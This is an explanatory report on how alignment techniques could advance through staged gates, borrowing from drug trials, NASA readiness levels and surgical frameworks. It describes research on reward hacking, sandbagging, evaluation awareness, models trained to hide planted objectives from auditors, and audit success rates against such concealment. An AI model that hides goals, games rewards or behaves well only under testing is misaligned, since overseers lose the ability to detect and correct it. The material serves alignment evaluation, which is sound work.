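# Defining the stages and gate criteria by which alignment techniques mature

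## Stages, gates and alignment techniques

An alignment technique is a repeatable procedure meant to make an AI model behave as intended, or to reveal that it does not. Researchers usually start with small, cheap tests of a new technique, and developers decide much later whether to use it on the models they release. In between, people must repeatedly judge whether the evidence justifies a larger and more expensive test. Drug companies and aerospace engineers follow set rules for these judgements. A drug candidate goes through a fixed sequence of trials, and NASA rates a new component on a nine-level readiness scale before it flies. Alignment research has no agreed sequence of stages, although machine-learning engineers have adapted the readiness scale to their own systems.

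### Three examples of a technique

Training on human preferences, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the most familiar alignment technique. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict which answer a person would pick. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The technique's weakness is that people pick answers that look good to them, which can include false ones.

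Training on written principles replaces many of those human choices with a document. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a version called constitutional AI in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second round, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human judgements about which answer is less harmful.

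Auditors check a model for hidden goals, which are objectives it pursues without disclosing them. They question the model at length, search its training data and examine the numerical activity inside the network, but they do not change the model. To test whether an audit works, researchers can plant a goal in a model and see whether auditors who have not been told the goal can find it.

Preference training and principle training succeed if the model behaves better afterwards, while an audit succeeds if the investigators find whatever problems the model has. A clean result doesn't by itself show that an audit succeeded, because a poor audit can produce one by missing problems.

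### Stage, gate, criterion, endpoint

A stage is a period of development defined by the question under test and the setting of the test. A gate is the decision point between two stages, where the people in charge advance a technique, send it back for rework or drop it. The term comes from industry. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* uses "stage gates" to mean points at which a project has to meet its criteria before anyone commits more resources to it. Under the guide, if a technology is not mature enough to pass, the manager can switch to a mature alternative, keep working on the technology, or talk to the user about changing the requirements. Changing the requirements is reasonable when the user knows exactly what is being given up, but riskier in a field where people still argue about what the requirement is.

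A gate criterion is a result, stated before the test, that a technique must achieve to pass. The closest term in NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's requirements for systems engineering, is "success criteria". These are specific accomplishments that a team must demonstrate before the work can progress, and they go into the plan for the review. NASA also assigns each gate a "Decision Authority", who determines whether the project is ready to move on. Writing the criterion down early matters because a team that chooses it after seeing the data can nearly always find some number that improved.

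The endpoint is the outcome that a test measures to decide whether the technique worked. The term is medical, and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, defines it as "a precisely defined variable intended to reflect an outcome of interest". A precise definition normally specifies the type of assessment, its timing, the tools used and, where necessary, how to combine several measurements of one person. A trial may have many endpoints, but its primary endpoints determine whether the study met its objective, according to NCATS, a US centre for translational research.

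Suppose a technique is meant to make a model lie less. The endpoint might be the share of 1,000 fixed questions on which the model gives an answer that a particular grading procedure marks as knowingly false, measured after the last training step. The gate criterion might be that this share is at most half that of an otherwise identical model without the technique. Changing the grading procedure or measuring before the last training step would create a different endpoint, and the old criterion would no longer apply.

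### The drug sequence

Before anyone takes a new drug, its developer studies it in the laboratory and in animals. This preclinical stage tests whether the compound is promising enough, and safe enough, to give to people. The developer then submits an investigational new drug application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The federal rule 21 CFR 312.21, reproduced in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, divides the human studies that follow into three phases.

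In phase 1, investigators give the drug to people for the first time, generally 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. They study how the body processes the drug, how the drug acts in the body, and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Early evidence of benefit is helpful, but phase 1 doesn't require it.

In Phase 2, investigators test whether the drug is effective in patients who have the disease, and they also look for common short-term side effects. The studies are typically well controlled, meaning they compare patients on the drug with similar patients who do not get it, and they usually involve no more than several hundred people.

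Phase 3 begins once preliminary evidence suggests that the drug is effective. Investigators study several hundred to several thousand subjects to get the information needed to weigh the drug's overall benefits against its risks and to tell physicians how to use it.

Phase 4 comes from a separate rule, 21 CFR 312.85, which FindLaw's *Phase 4 studies* reprints. When the FDA approves a drug, it may ask the company to agree to further studies of the drug's risks, benefits and best use, for example at other doses, in other groups of patients or over a longer period.

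21 CFR 312.21 sets out questions, rough numbers of subjects and a few links between phases, but no pass marks. Phase 1 has to yield enough knowledge of the drug to design sound phase 2 studies, and phases may overlap. The FDA directs much of its scrutiny at a study's plan, before there are any results. Under a neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), reviewers of phase 1 submissions concentrate on safety. For phases 2 and 3, they also judge the scientific quality of the proposed studies and the likelihood that the data could meet the legal standard for approval.

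### The nine readiness levels

NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s. There were seven at first and later nine, according to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. Shortened versions of the current definitions are listed below.

| Level | What the developers have done | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles | Published research |
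| 2 | Formulated a concept or application, still speculative | Paper study; for software, synthetic data |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function is feasible | Laboratory studies of separate elements |
| 4 | Built a rough working version and demonstrated basic function | Laboratory environment |
| 5 | Tested a medium-fidelity component with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
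| 6 | Tested a high-fidelity prototype that deals with all critical scaling issues | Relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a high-fidelity prototype | Operational environment |
| 8 | Qualified the final product through test and analysis | Tests matched to the intended operational environment |
| 9 | Operated the final product successfully | Actual mission |

Most of the scale depends on the distinction between three environments. In a laboratory environment, as NASA defines it, engineers test only to demonstrate the underlying principle and do not try to reproduce the conditions the system will meet in use. An operational environment is where the final product will work, which is space for flight hardware and the platform it will run on for software.

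A relevant environment is harder to define. NASA defines it as the specific subset of the operational environment that engineers need to demonstrate the critical "risk" aspects of the product's performance. Choosing that subset therefore depends on a view about what is likely to go wrong. One of NASA's examples for level 5 is a proposed six-metre space telescope made of several petals and operating at 30 kelvin. How well each petal performs in the cold depends on its material, so engineers make one-metre mirrors from different materials, test them at 30 kelvin and extrapolate to the full-sized mirror. The test reproduces the cold but not most other conditions in space. At level 6 the example is a full-scale prototype of two mirrors and their supporting structure, which engineers subject to heat distortion and launch vibration. The level 7 example is the Mars Pathfinder rover, which drove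 on Mars.

A successful test in a "relevant" environment may prove little if the engineers are wrong about the main risk. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, guidance for the agency's engineers, warns that what is relevant to one application may not be relevant to another. The required test environment also differs between scales. ISED, the Canadian government department for innovation and industry, specifies a "simulated" environment for levels 5 and 6. For level 7, the US Department of Energy, whose scale GAO reproduces, accepts a full-scale demonstration in a relevant environment, while NASA requires an operational one, so "level 7" is ambiguous unless the scale is named.

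Two other rules in NASA's guidance are relevant to alignment. A system's level is that of its least mature element. And a system that has flown successfully, at level 9, drops back to level 5, at least initially, when engineers put it into a different architecture and environment. Developers are in a similar position when they apply an existing alignment technique to a new generation of models.

At levels 4 to 7, NASA requires a documented test whose results agree with analytical predictions. At level 5, the team must also document its scaling requirements and predict performance for the next phase. These predictions require a theory good enough to produce a number in advance, which alignment researchers seldom have. Arguably, most of their techniques could not meet the level 5 criterion as written, however good the test results were.

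### What the two ladders measure

The drug phases and the readiness levels are based on different things, although they look similar and people borrow from them interchangeably. The readiness scale, as GAO puts it, is "ordered according to the characteristics of the demonstration or testing environment", so a technology moves up as its tests become more realistic. A drug advances through the phases as investigators learn more about an outcome in patients.

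A technology's setting can be far more or less realistic than the evidence for its performance is strong. A drug in phase 1 is already inside a human body, where doctors will eventually use it, so on realism of setting alone it would rank near the top of NASA's scale. Yet nobody knows whether it helps. Engineers can state quite exactly how well the one-metre telescope mirror performs in the cold, although it has never left the ground.

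The readiness scale can largely leave out outcomes because engineers rarely disagree about whether a mirror focuses light or an engine produces thrust. In medicine, a drug can have every intended effect in the body and still leave the patient no better off, so the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group ties clinical benefit to how a person "feels, functions, or survives". The contrast is only partial, since NASA's success criteria include measured performance and phase 3 trials cover more patients than phase 2 trials. But GAO states that a readiness assessment does not establish whether a system can achieve its performance goals.

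Alignment researchers can easily order test settings by realism, from a toy model to a small model, a large model and a released product. But medicine also judges treatments by how patients feel, function and survive, and alignment has no equivalent measure that the field accepts. A technique can therefore advance through every setting while the evidence that it works barely improves.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

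Medicine also distinguishes efficacy from effectiveness. *Criteria for Distinguishing Effectiveness From Efficacy Trials in Systematic Reviews* (Gartlehner, Hansen and Nissman, 2006) defines efficacy trials as those that determine whether an intervention produces the expected result under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness trials as those that measure how much good it does in everyday clinical settings. A comparison table in *Making trials matter* distinguishes between whether an intervention can work and whether it does work in normal practice. In an efficacy trial, investigators select participants carefully, often exclude people who take their medicine irregularly, and monitor adherence closely. They often measure a short-term surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the outcome they care about. In an effectiveness trial, they accept nearly anyone with the condition and let doctors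 apply the treatment flexibly.

Gartlehner and colleagues treat efficacy and effectiveness as ends of a continuum, with a trade-off between them. Random allocation and blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment) make it clearer that the treatment caused the result, but they also remove the preferences and relationships that shape results in an ordinary clinic. Usage varies, and the federal rule uses "effectiveness" even for phase 2, whose small, tightly controlled studies are closer to the efficacy end.

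The distinction carries over to alignment fairly well. A technique has efficacy if it changes a model's behaviour when researchers apply it carefully, as the last training step, and test the model on the kind of prompts they had in mind. Efficacy is weak evidence of effectiveness, which means that the change survives the developer's later training steps and then the users, some of whom will try to undo it.

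### A provisional match

Four stages recur in accounts of how alignment techniques develop. The table matches them to both ladders, and a question mark indicates a doubtful match. "Frontier scale" means the size and training process of the most capable models at the time of the test.

| Stage | Question under test | Drug sequence | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy demonstration | Can the technique produce the effect at all, in a setting built to show it? | Preclinical | 3 to 4 |
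| Small-model validation | Does the effect appear in ordinary language models well below frontier scale? | Preclinical, or phase 2 (?) | 4 to 5 (?) |
| Frontier-scale test | Does the effect hold in a model at frontier scale? | Phase 2 or 3 (?) | 6 (?) |
| Production use | Does the technique keep working in released models, with ordinary users? | Phase 4 (?) | 7 to 9 (?) |

Small-model validation is the hardest to place. If a small model is to a frontier model what a mouse is to a person, the results are preclinical and justify only a further test. If it is more like a small group of patients, the results already count as evidence that the technique works. Nobody has settled which comparison is right, and the answer may vary by technique. NASA accepts small versions at level 5 of its readiness scale, as with the one-metre mirrors, but only if the engineers can state how performance changes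 with size.

A frontier-scale test reaches level 6 only if its environment also contains the main risk. One such risk is that a model behaves well only when it recognises that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A test that the model recognises leaves that risk out, however large the model is.

Production use of an alignment technique resembles a phase 4 drug trial only in its timing. Phase 4 trials study a drug that was approved after controlled trials, whereas a developer is free to put a technique into a released model on much weaker evidence. Technology readiness level 9 is also difficult to apply, because it requires successful operation and someone has to be able to recognise success.

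Phase 1 has no row in the table. None of the four stages is mainly about side effects, though an alignment technique can make a model less useful or teach it to hide the behaviour the technique was supposed to remove.

Most of the question marks arise because the field has no agreed endpoint. Suppose two teams test the same technique on the same model. One counts harmful answers to a fixed list of prompts and finds a large drop. The other lets an auditor spend hours trying to draw out misbehaviour and finds no change. Neither team has made a mistake, but they would disagree about whether the technique has passed its gate. A stage probability, the chance that a technique which has passed one gate will pass the next, also depends on the choice of measure. A drug company can estimate this chance because past candidates faced endpoints that regulators and companies both recognised. Until alignment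 researchers agree on a measure, "a 30 per cent chance of passing" has no fixed meaning.

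## What counts as one technique

Nobody can say what stage an alignment technique has reached until researchers specify which adjustments leave it the same technique. A drug is the same molecule in phase 3 as in phase 1, so the results of earlier trials still apply to it. An alignment technique is a procedure that researchers adjust as they go, so earlier results may not apply to the current version.

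### Four things under one name

Developers sometimes have to train a model on examples that contain behaviour they don't want. Coding examples may include reward hacking, where a program passes the test that scores it without solving the problem. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt. They expected the model to learn to behave that way only when asked. Developers then leave the request out when the model is in use. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings, mostly with small open models.

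"Inoculation prompting" can mean the general idea, a written recipe that another team could follow, one implementation of that recipe, or the resulting trained model. Whether it has passed a gate depends on which of these the term refers to.

Anthropic has used the idea of inoculation prompting in training production models, according to a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues cited in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Yet the experiments in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) still cover only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, so the idea is in the last stage and in small-model validation at the same time. It is also nearly impossible for an idea to fail a gate, because its supporters can blame any bad result on the version tested.

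The recipe has a more mixed record. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, the amount of bad behaviour an instruction brought out correlated with how well it worked in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was a Qwen 2 base model, which had not learned to follow instructions. None of the candidate instructions made it cheat, so the rule could not rank them, but training with them still reduced cheating. The recipe also covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, so its production use is not a test of this recipe.

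Results for a single implementation are clearer but don't generalize far. In one setting, the researchers trained a small model on maths conversations that taught it to agree with the user. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but the effect shrank sharply when they changed "Behave" to "Respond".

For the finished model, the answer depends on which prompts the tester uses. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on three misaligned datasets with inoculation prompts. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if the new prompt meant the opposite.

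### What drug approval takes for granted

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether drug-style approval would suit the most advanced AI systems. Under this kind of approval, a regulator makes a firm run tests and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They list several conditions that make this possible for drugs. There must be an identifiable unit to approve, such as the molecule. The harms to look for, called adverse events in medicine, must be mostly familiar and measurable. The regulator also needs to know which firms are developing products and confirm that they are running the tests, which is easier in an industry with a manageable number of firms.

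Carpenter and Ezell wrote about AI systems. The last column below extends their conditions to techniques.

| Condition | Drug | Model | Alignment technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable unit | Yes, the molecule | Partly: later fine-tuning and added software change its behaviour | Only if someone writes down the recipe and its limits |
| Known adverse events | Mostly | Poorly: some harms may be ones nobody has imagined | Partly: researchers name the target behaviour but may not foresee side effects |
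| Methods to measure them | Well established | Immature, and tests can mislead | Workable in small models, where researchers can induce the behaviour |
| Visible developers and tests | Largely | Partly: few firms, but limited disclosure | Mainly for published research |

A model meets the first condition better than a technique does, because its weights, the numbers set by training, are a definite object at any given moment, even if a customer can alter them the next day. Adverse events are somewhat easier to identify and count for a technique, at least early on. Regulators can estimate the risk of liver damage from a drug because it is a known event and common enough to count. Wichers and colleagues could count reward hacking for a similar reason, since they had trained one model only on examples of it. The worst things a released model might do are much rarer and harder to list.

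A well-defined unit also lets researchers pool their data. The FDA can combine data from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If two laboratories report success with "inoculation prompting" but used different instructions, models and kinds of training, we may learn very little from combining their results.

However, Carpenter and Ezell point out that the law helps define the molecule as a unit, through categories such as "Investigational New Drug". Alignment researchers could likewise agree on a unit by convention, without needing a regulator.

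### Technique gates and release gates

A technique gate is used to decide whether a procedure merits a larger test. The evidence comes from comparing training runs with and without the procedure, preferably on several models. A release gate is used to decide whether a particular model is fit for people to use, and the evidence is about that model, regardless of what caused its behavior.

A model can pass a release gate even if one of its alignment techniques did nothing, perhaps because the training data contained little bad behaviour. A technique that halves the rate of some dangerous behaviour has clearly worked, but the model may still be too dangerous to release.

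The gate for a technique also has to count training runs, whereas a release gate can count test prompts given to one model. Ten thousand prompts can describe that model quite precisely, but it is still the result of one training run. Wichers and colleagues generally averaged their results over at least five runs because the same procedure can turn out differently each time. A developer about to release a frontier model usually has only one final version, and no otherwise identical model trained without the technique to compare it with. Passing a release gate is therefore weak evidence that any particular technique used to train the model works.

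### How surgeons and psychologists fix a procedure

Surgeons also have to evaluate procedures that change as their inventors learn. The IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study), introduced in 2009, includes a separate stage for these changes. *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) describes how an operation moves through the framework. Surgeons first try the operation on one patient or a handful. In the development stage, a small team treats a few tens of patients, usually in one hospital, and modifies the operation along the way. The team should report every case in order and explain when and why it changed the operation. *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* describes a team in the Netherlands that did this with an online form. After each operation, the surgeons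 assessed its steps and recorded what to improve next time.

The development stage ends when the operation is stable enough for other hospitals to replicate. In the exploration stage, more surgeons take it up, commonly with over 100 patients, and agree on a definition of the operation "and acceptable variants". Small differences in technique are still common, and investigators can plan to compare them. The operation goes into a randomised trial against the current treatment only after this stage.

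It is hard to know when an operation has stopped changing. According to the IDEAL Collaboration's *2019 Update of the IDEAL Framework*, development is over when nobody intends "further major modifications". BMJ Surgery IT (2023) says it ends when operators see no potential for further improvement, a point an ambitious surgeon might never reach. Neither source defines a major modification. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (Olivier, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 studies that used IDEAL and found 425 modifications, but more than a quarter of the studies reported none, and only two described how large the changes were. An earlier review of 49 articles, *Development of a conceptual framework for reporting modifications in surgical innovation*, found no explicit definition of a modification. Alignment researchers who borrowed IDEAL would get a sensible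 order of work but would still have to decide which changes matter.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a Stage Model for behavioural treatments, such as therapy for insomnia. As Science of Behavior Change describes it, the model begins with basic science in Stage 0. Researchers create, adapt and pilot a treatment in Stage I. They then test its efficacy when research staff deliver it in Stage II and when community therapists deliver it in Stage III. In Stage IV they measure its effectiveness in ordinary practice, and in Stage V they study how to get clinics to adopt it.

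Researchers modify a behavioral intervention in Stage I, and they can return to that stage after any later one. *Similarities and important distinctions between drug and behavioral intervention development* (Fisher, Winger and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with drug development, where the biological rationale is essentially settled before human trials begin. Fisher, Winger and colleagues think a return to Stage I is likely before Stage III unless the early work took place in the community.

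IDEAL fixes the steps of the operation but allows agreed variants. The NIH model relies on a detailed protocol, training materials and checks that therapists follow the protocol. Researchers using the model also study at every stage how the treatment works. *Does prism adaptation treatment reduce spatial neglect and improve function?*, a review of a treatment studied under the NIH model, goes further and says that behavioural interventions are defined by their mechanisms.

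Researchers don't yet understand the mechanisms of alignment techniques well enough to identify a technique by its mechanism, though doing so would let the wording change freely as long as the mechanism stayed the same. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that inoculated models might learn to show a trait only when something in the prompt triggers it. The November 2026 experiments fit this view, because prompts that brought the behaviour back also put the model into an internal state close to the one it was in during training. This evidence is only correlational, so for now a written protocol is a safer way to identify a technique.

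### Retuning a recipe for a new model

A team may want to take a recipe that works on one model and use it on another. Researchers did this when they tried a weak-to-strong method, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, on Claude Sonnet 4. If some settings have to change, as they probably will, is it still the same technique?

If a technique specifies how to choose its settings, choosing new ones is part of applying it. A team that uses Wichers and colleagues' selection rule to find an instruction for a new model is still testing their technique, and a bad result counts against it. In the maths setting, three instructions strongly encouraged the model to agree with the user but worked poorly as inoculations. These results are failures of the rule and should not be excused as unlucky wording.

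If the team abandons the rule and searches by hand until something works, it has a different recipe. For the Qwen 2 base model, for example, the rule produced no answer, so anyone choosing an instruction had to use another method.

Fisher and colleagues describe a comparable change in medicine. Mindfulness-based therapy for insomnia was already a group treatment. To offer it to people with blood cancer, researchers changed it to individual, remote sessions and added ways to cope with pain and fatigue. They renamed the adapted version Nite2Day and put it through Stage I, starting with focus groups of patients and clinicians. The older therapy's results were a good reason to try the new one, but it still needed a pilot.

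The same recipe can also give different results if it leaves out a detail that affects the outcome, such as where the training answers come from. Dubiński and colleagues found that less of the hidden misbehaviour was left after inoculation when the training answers came from the model itself, or when they included written reasoning, though some remained in both cases.

### Several techniques in one run

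Developers often apply several techniques to the same model. If the model then behaves well, it may be impossible to tell which technique was responsible.

Dubiński and colleagues studied three remedies separately: inoculation, mixing harmless examples into the bad data, and further training on harmless examples afterwards. All three could make a model look well behaved on standard questions. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code. A developer who used all three remedies and ran only the standard questions would probably see a clean result, but would learn almost nothing about any one remedy.

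The obvious solution is to train more models, leaving out some of the techniques each time. Three techniques have eight possible combinations, including none, so training each combination five times would take 40 runs. Removing one technique at a time needs only four combinations, or 20 runs, but if two techniques do the same job, removing either one makes no difference and both appear useless. At frontier scale, even 20 runs is probably infeasible.

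Techniques may also interact. The separate *Inoculation Prompting* paper reports that inoculating a model against writing in Spanish also changed how well it learned to write in capitals, which its authors could not explain. When nobody can separate the effects, only the combination has passed the gate. Nite2Day combines mindfulness, sleep training and symptom management, so a trial of the whole package doesn't show that each part helps.

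### When a change creates a new candidate

It is most useful to count a written procedure and its limits as one technique. Before a gate, the team should state what the procedure does, how to choose its settings, which models and kinds of training it covers, which other techniques may be used with it, and which variants count as equivalent. The candidate stays the same unless a change falls outside those limits. Such a change creates a new candidate, which returns to the earliest stage whose question has to be answered again.

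Under this rule, a technique stays the same when developers pick a new instruction by the stated method, but moving from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning creates a new candidate. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also describes a new candidate, because it applies the idea of inoculation prompting in a different phase of training and relies on a newly coined token whose meaning the model has to learn. That version should start again at small-model validation, since the gates passed by ordinary inoculation prompting don't count for it. Its developers would still be wise to test for the older technique's known failures. One of them did reappear when prompts resembling those used in training brought misaligned behaviour back.

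A combination that passes as a whole counts as one candidate. If the developer later drops a component, what remains is a new candidate unless earlier runs showed that it works without that component.

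## Toy demonstrations and small-model validation

The two earliest stages, toy demonstration and small-model validation, differ mainly in where the problem comes from.

In a toy demonstration, the experimenters build the problem and know the answer before they start. For example, they might plant a goal in a model for auditors to find. Passing shows that the technique can work in conditions its inventors chose. The test is worth running because many ideas fail even in those conditions, but the inventors may have built a problem that happens to suit their technique.

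For small-model validation, researchers need an ordinary pretrained model that misbehaves without having been made to do so for the experiment. They compare the treated model with a baseline, usually the same model without the technique, on a held-out evaluation, which is one that nobody used to develop or select the technique.

The boundary between toy demonstrations and small-model validation isn't sharp. Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on ordinary small models and compared it with a baseline, but they supplied the bad training data themselves. Since the technique is meant for bad training data, the test seems to count as small-model validation, provided the data resemble what developers actually have.

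### Model organisms

In alignment research, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. The name comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for people. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) defines model organisms as "empirical proxies for studying future risks in controlled conditions". They are useful for testing audits because researchers already know which flaw the audit should find.

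*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 model organisms built from seven models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained some to believe false facts, some on bad medical or financial advice, and six to hide a word while giving hints about it. Such narrow training leaves marks in the model's internal activity that an investigator can read. An audit tested on these models may therefore be detecting traces of the training that planted the flaw rather than the flaw itself.

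One remedy is to let the flaw arise more naturally. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* calls for a model organism with a plausible training story, meaning that the real model could acquire the flaw by a similar route. It also calls for findings that carry over to the real model and an organism that is cheap to build, and it notes that these aims conflict. Training a flaw in directly is usually cheaper.

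### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model organism and had four human teams investigate it. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in preference training by exploiting their errors.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues planted the hidden objective in their model. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. If the model also exploited the few biases left out of this second phase, it had probably learned a general objective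 and not just a list of habits.

The auditors did not know the objective. They could run behavioural tests and examine the network's internal activity, and some teams could also search the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

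Only one team was in that position, so it is hard to separate the effect of access from the team's skill. Access plausibly mattered, though, because the training data contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. A model that picked up the same objective by accident would probably not have such documents in its training data, so an audit that relies on finding them might fail. Automated investigators have also done much worse than the human teams. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI investigator solved the game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions.

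### Why size is not realism

For the purposes of a gate, this game is a toy demonstration even when researchers play it with a large model, because the experimenters made the flaw and know the answer. This applies to the version by Sheshadri and colleagues, who rebuilt the model organism from Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters as the biggest models in most small-model work.

The replication also shows how much a technique's success can depend on how the flaw was introduced. Marks and colleagues had some success with two techniques that avoid the model's usual role as assistant. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message, and 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the biases. In the other, the model completes a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, and 11.4 per cent did. Both techniques failed almost completely when Sheshadri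 and colleagues used a different training method to plant and conceal the objective. They also used a different underlying model, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

AuditBench offers a cleaner comparison because every test starts from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in it, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that display it. They then used both a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 56 models in all. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

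The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best added tool, in which a second model writes many openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from models trained on documents, where the success rate exceeded 80 per cent whichever concealment method the researchers used. The gain was modest for models trained on conversations, and it largely disappeared with the stronger concealment training. Some tools that helped with the easy models made the agent worse on the hard ones.

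An auditing technique could therefore pass or fail at 70 billion parameters depending on how the experimenters planted the flaw, which has nothing to do with model size. A gate criterion such as "finds the hidden behaviour in 60 per cent of large models" leaves out this condition, which is the most important one. The criterion should specify the planting method, and preferably require success with more than one.

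The gate should also limit false alarms. Marks and colleagues gave their auditors no healthy models, so a team that suspected everything would not have been penalized. Taylor and colleagues did include healthy models in their study of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, but their auditors could not reliably tell them from the sandbagging models. Auditors did better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), where they identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two healthy models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so this was an easier test than Marks and colleagues' hidden-objective game.

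Auditing techniques are especially hard to move beyond the toy stage. Researchers can test a training technique on a model that misbehaves without having been made to, because they can count its bad answers before and after training. To test an audit, they need a complete list of the model's problems to check the findings against, and nobody has one for a model whose problems weren't planted.

### Ten failures in small models

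The largest recent example of small-model validation is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents were put in charge of inventing techniques to fix ten common alignment failures. The agents worked on open models that already showed these failures without anyone deliberately planting them. Anthropic had previously given Claude a similar job in a study of weak-to-strong supervision.

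Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and described it in a short paper without results. A monitor checked the code against the rules, which forbade training on benchmark data or on answers copied from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result and posted it on a shared leaderboard. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising.

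Chen and colleagues chose a target model with substantial room for improvement on each failure. They excluded pairings in which the model already scored above 0.9 on any of the safety benchmarks, or below 0.05, since a score near zero may mean the model can't do the task at all. The table gives the best method's score for each failure and the larger model on which they later tried a leading method.

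| Failure | What the model does | Target model | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B (2×) |
| Deception | Contradicts under pressure what it states when asked neutrally | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B (4.5×) |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B (2×) |
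| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B (1.8×) |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B (2×) |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B (3.7×) |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B (4.7×) |
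| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B (2.7×) |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it lacks the knowledge | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B (2×) |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B (2×) |

### The "gap closed" score

The agents tried to raise a score built from three to five benchmarks for each failure. For a single benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

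(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the untreated model's score and the optimum is a perfect 1. If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 after training, it has closed half the gap. A negative value means that the method made things worse.

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each, which is the nth root of the product of the n shares. Shares of 90, 90 and 10 per cent have an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. If the third share is zero, the ordinary average is still 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by excelling on the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. On sycophancy, the winning method closed about 68 per cent of the gap on a benchmark of feedback to users and 33 per cent on one of personal advice, but the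 weakest of the three results lowered the combined score.

The score depends on the starting point, so a method that moves a model from 0.90 to 0.95 gets the same score as one that moves a model from 0.20 to 0.60, because both close half the gap. Each failure also has its own benchmarks and target model, so the 96 per cent for reward hacking and the 26 per cent for sycophancy don't show that reward hacking is easier to fix.

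### Tests outside the leaderboard

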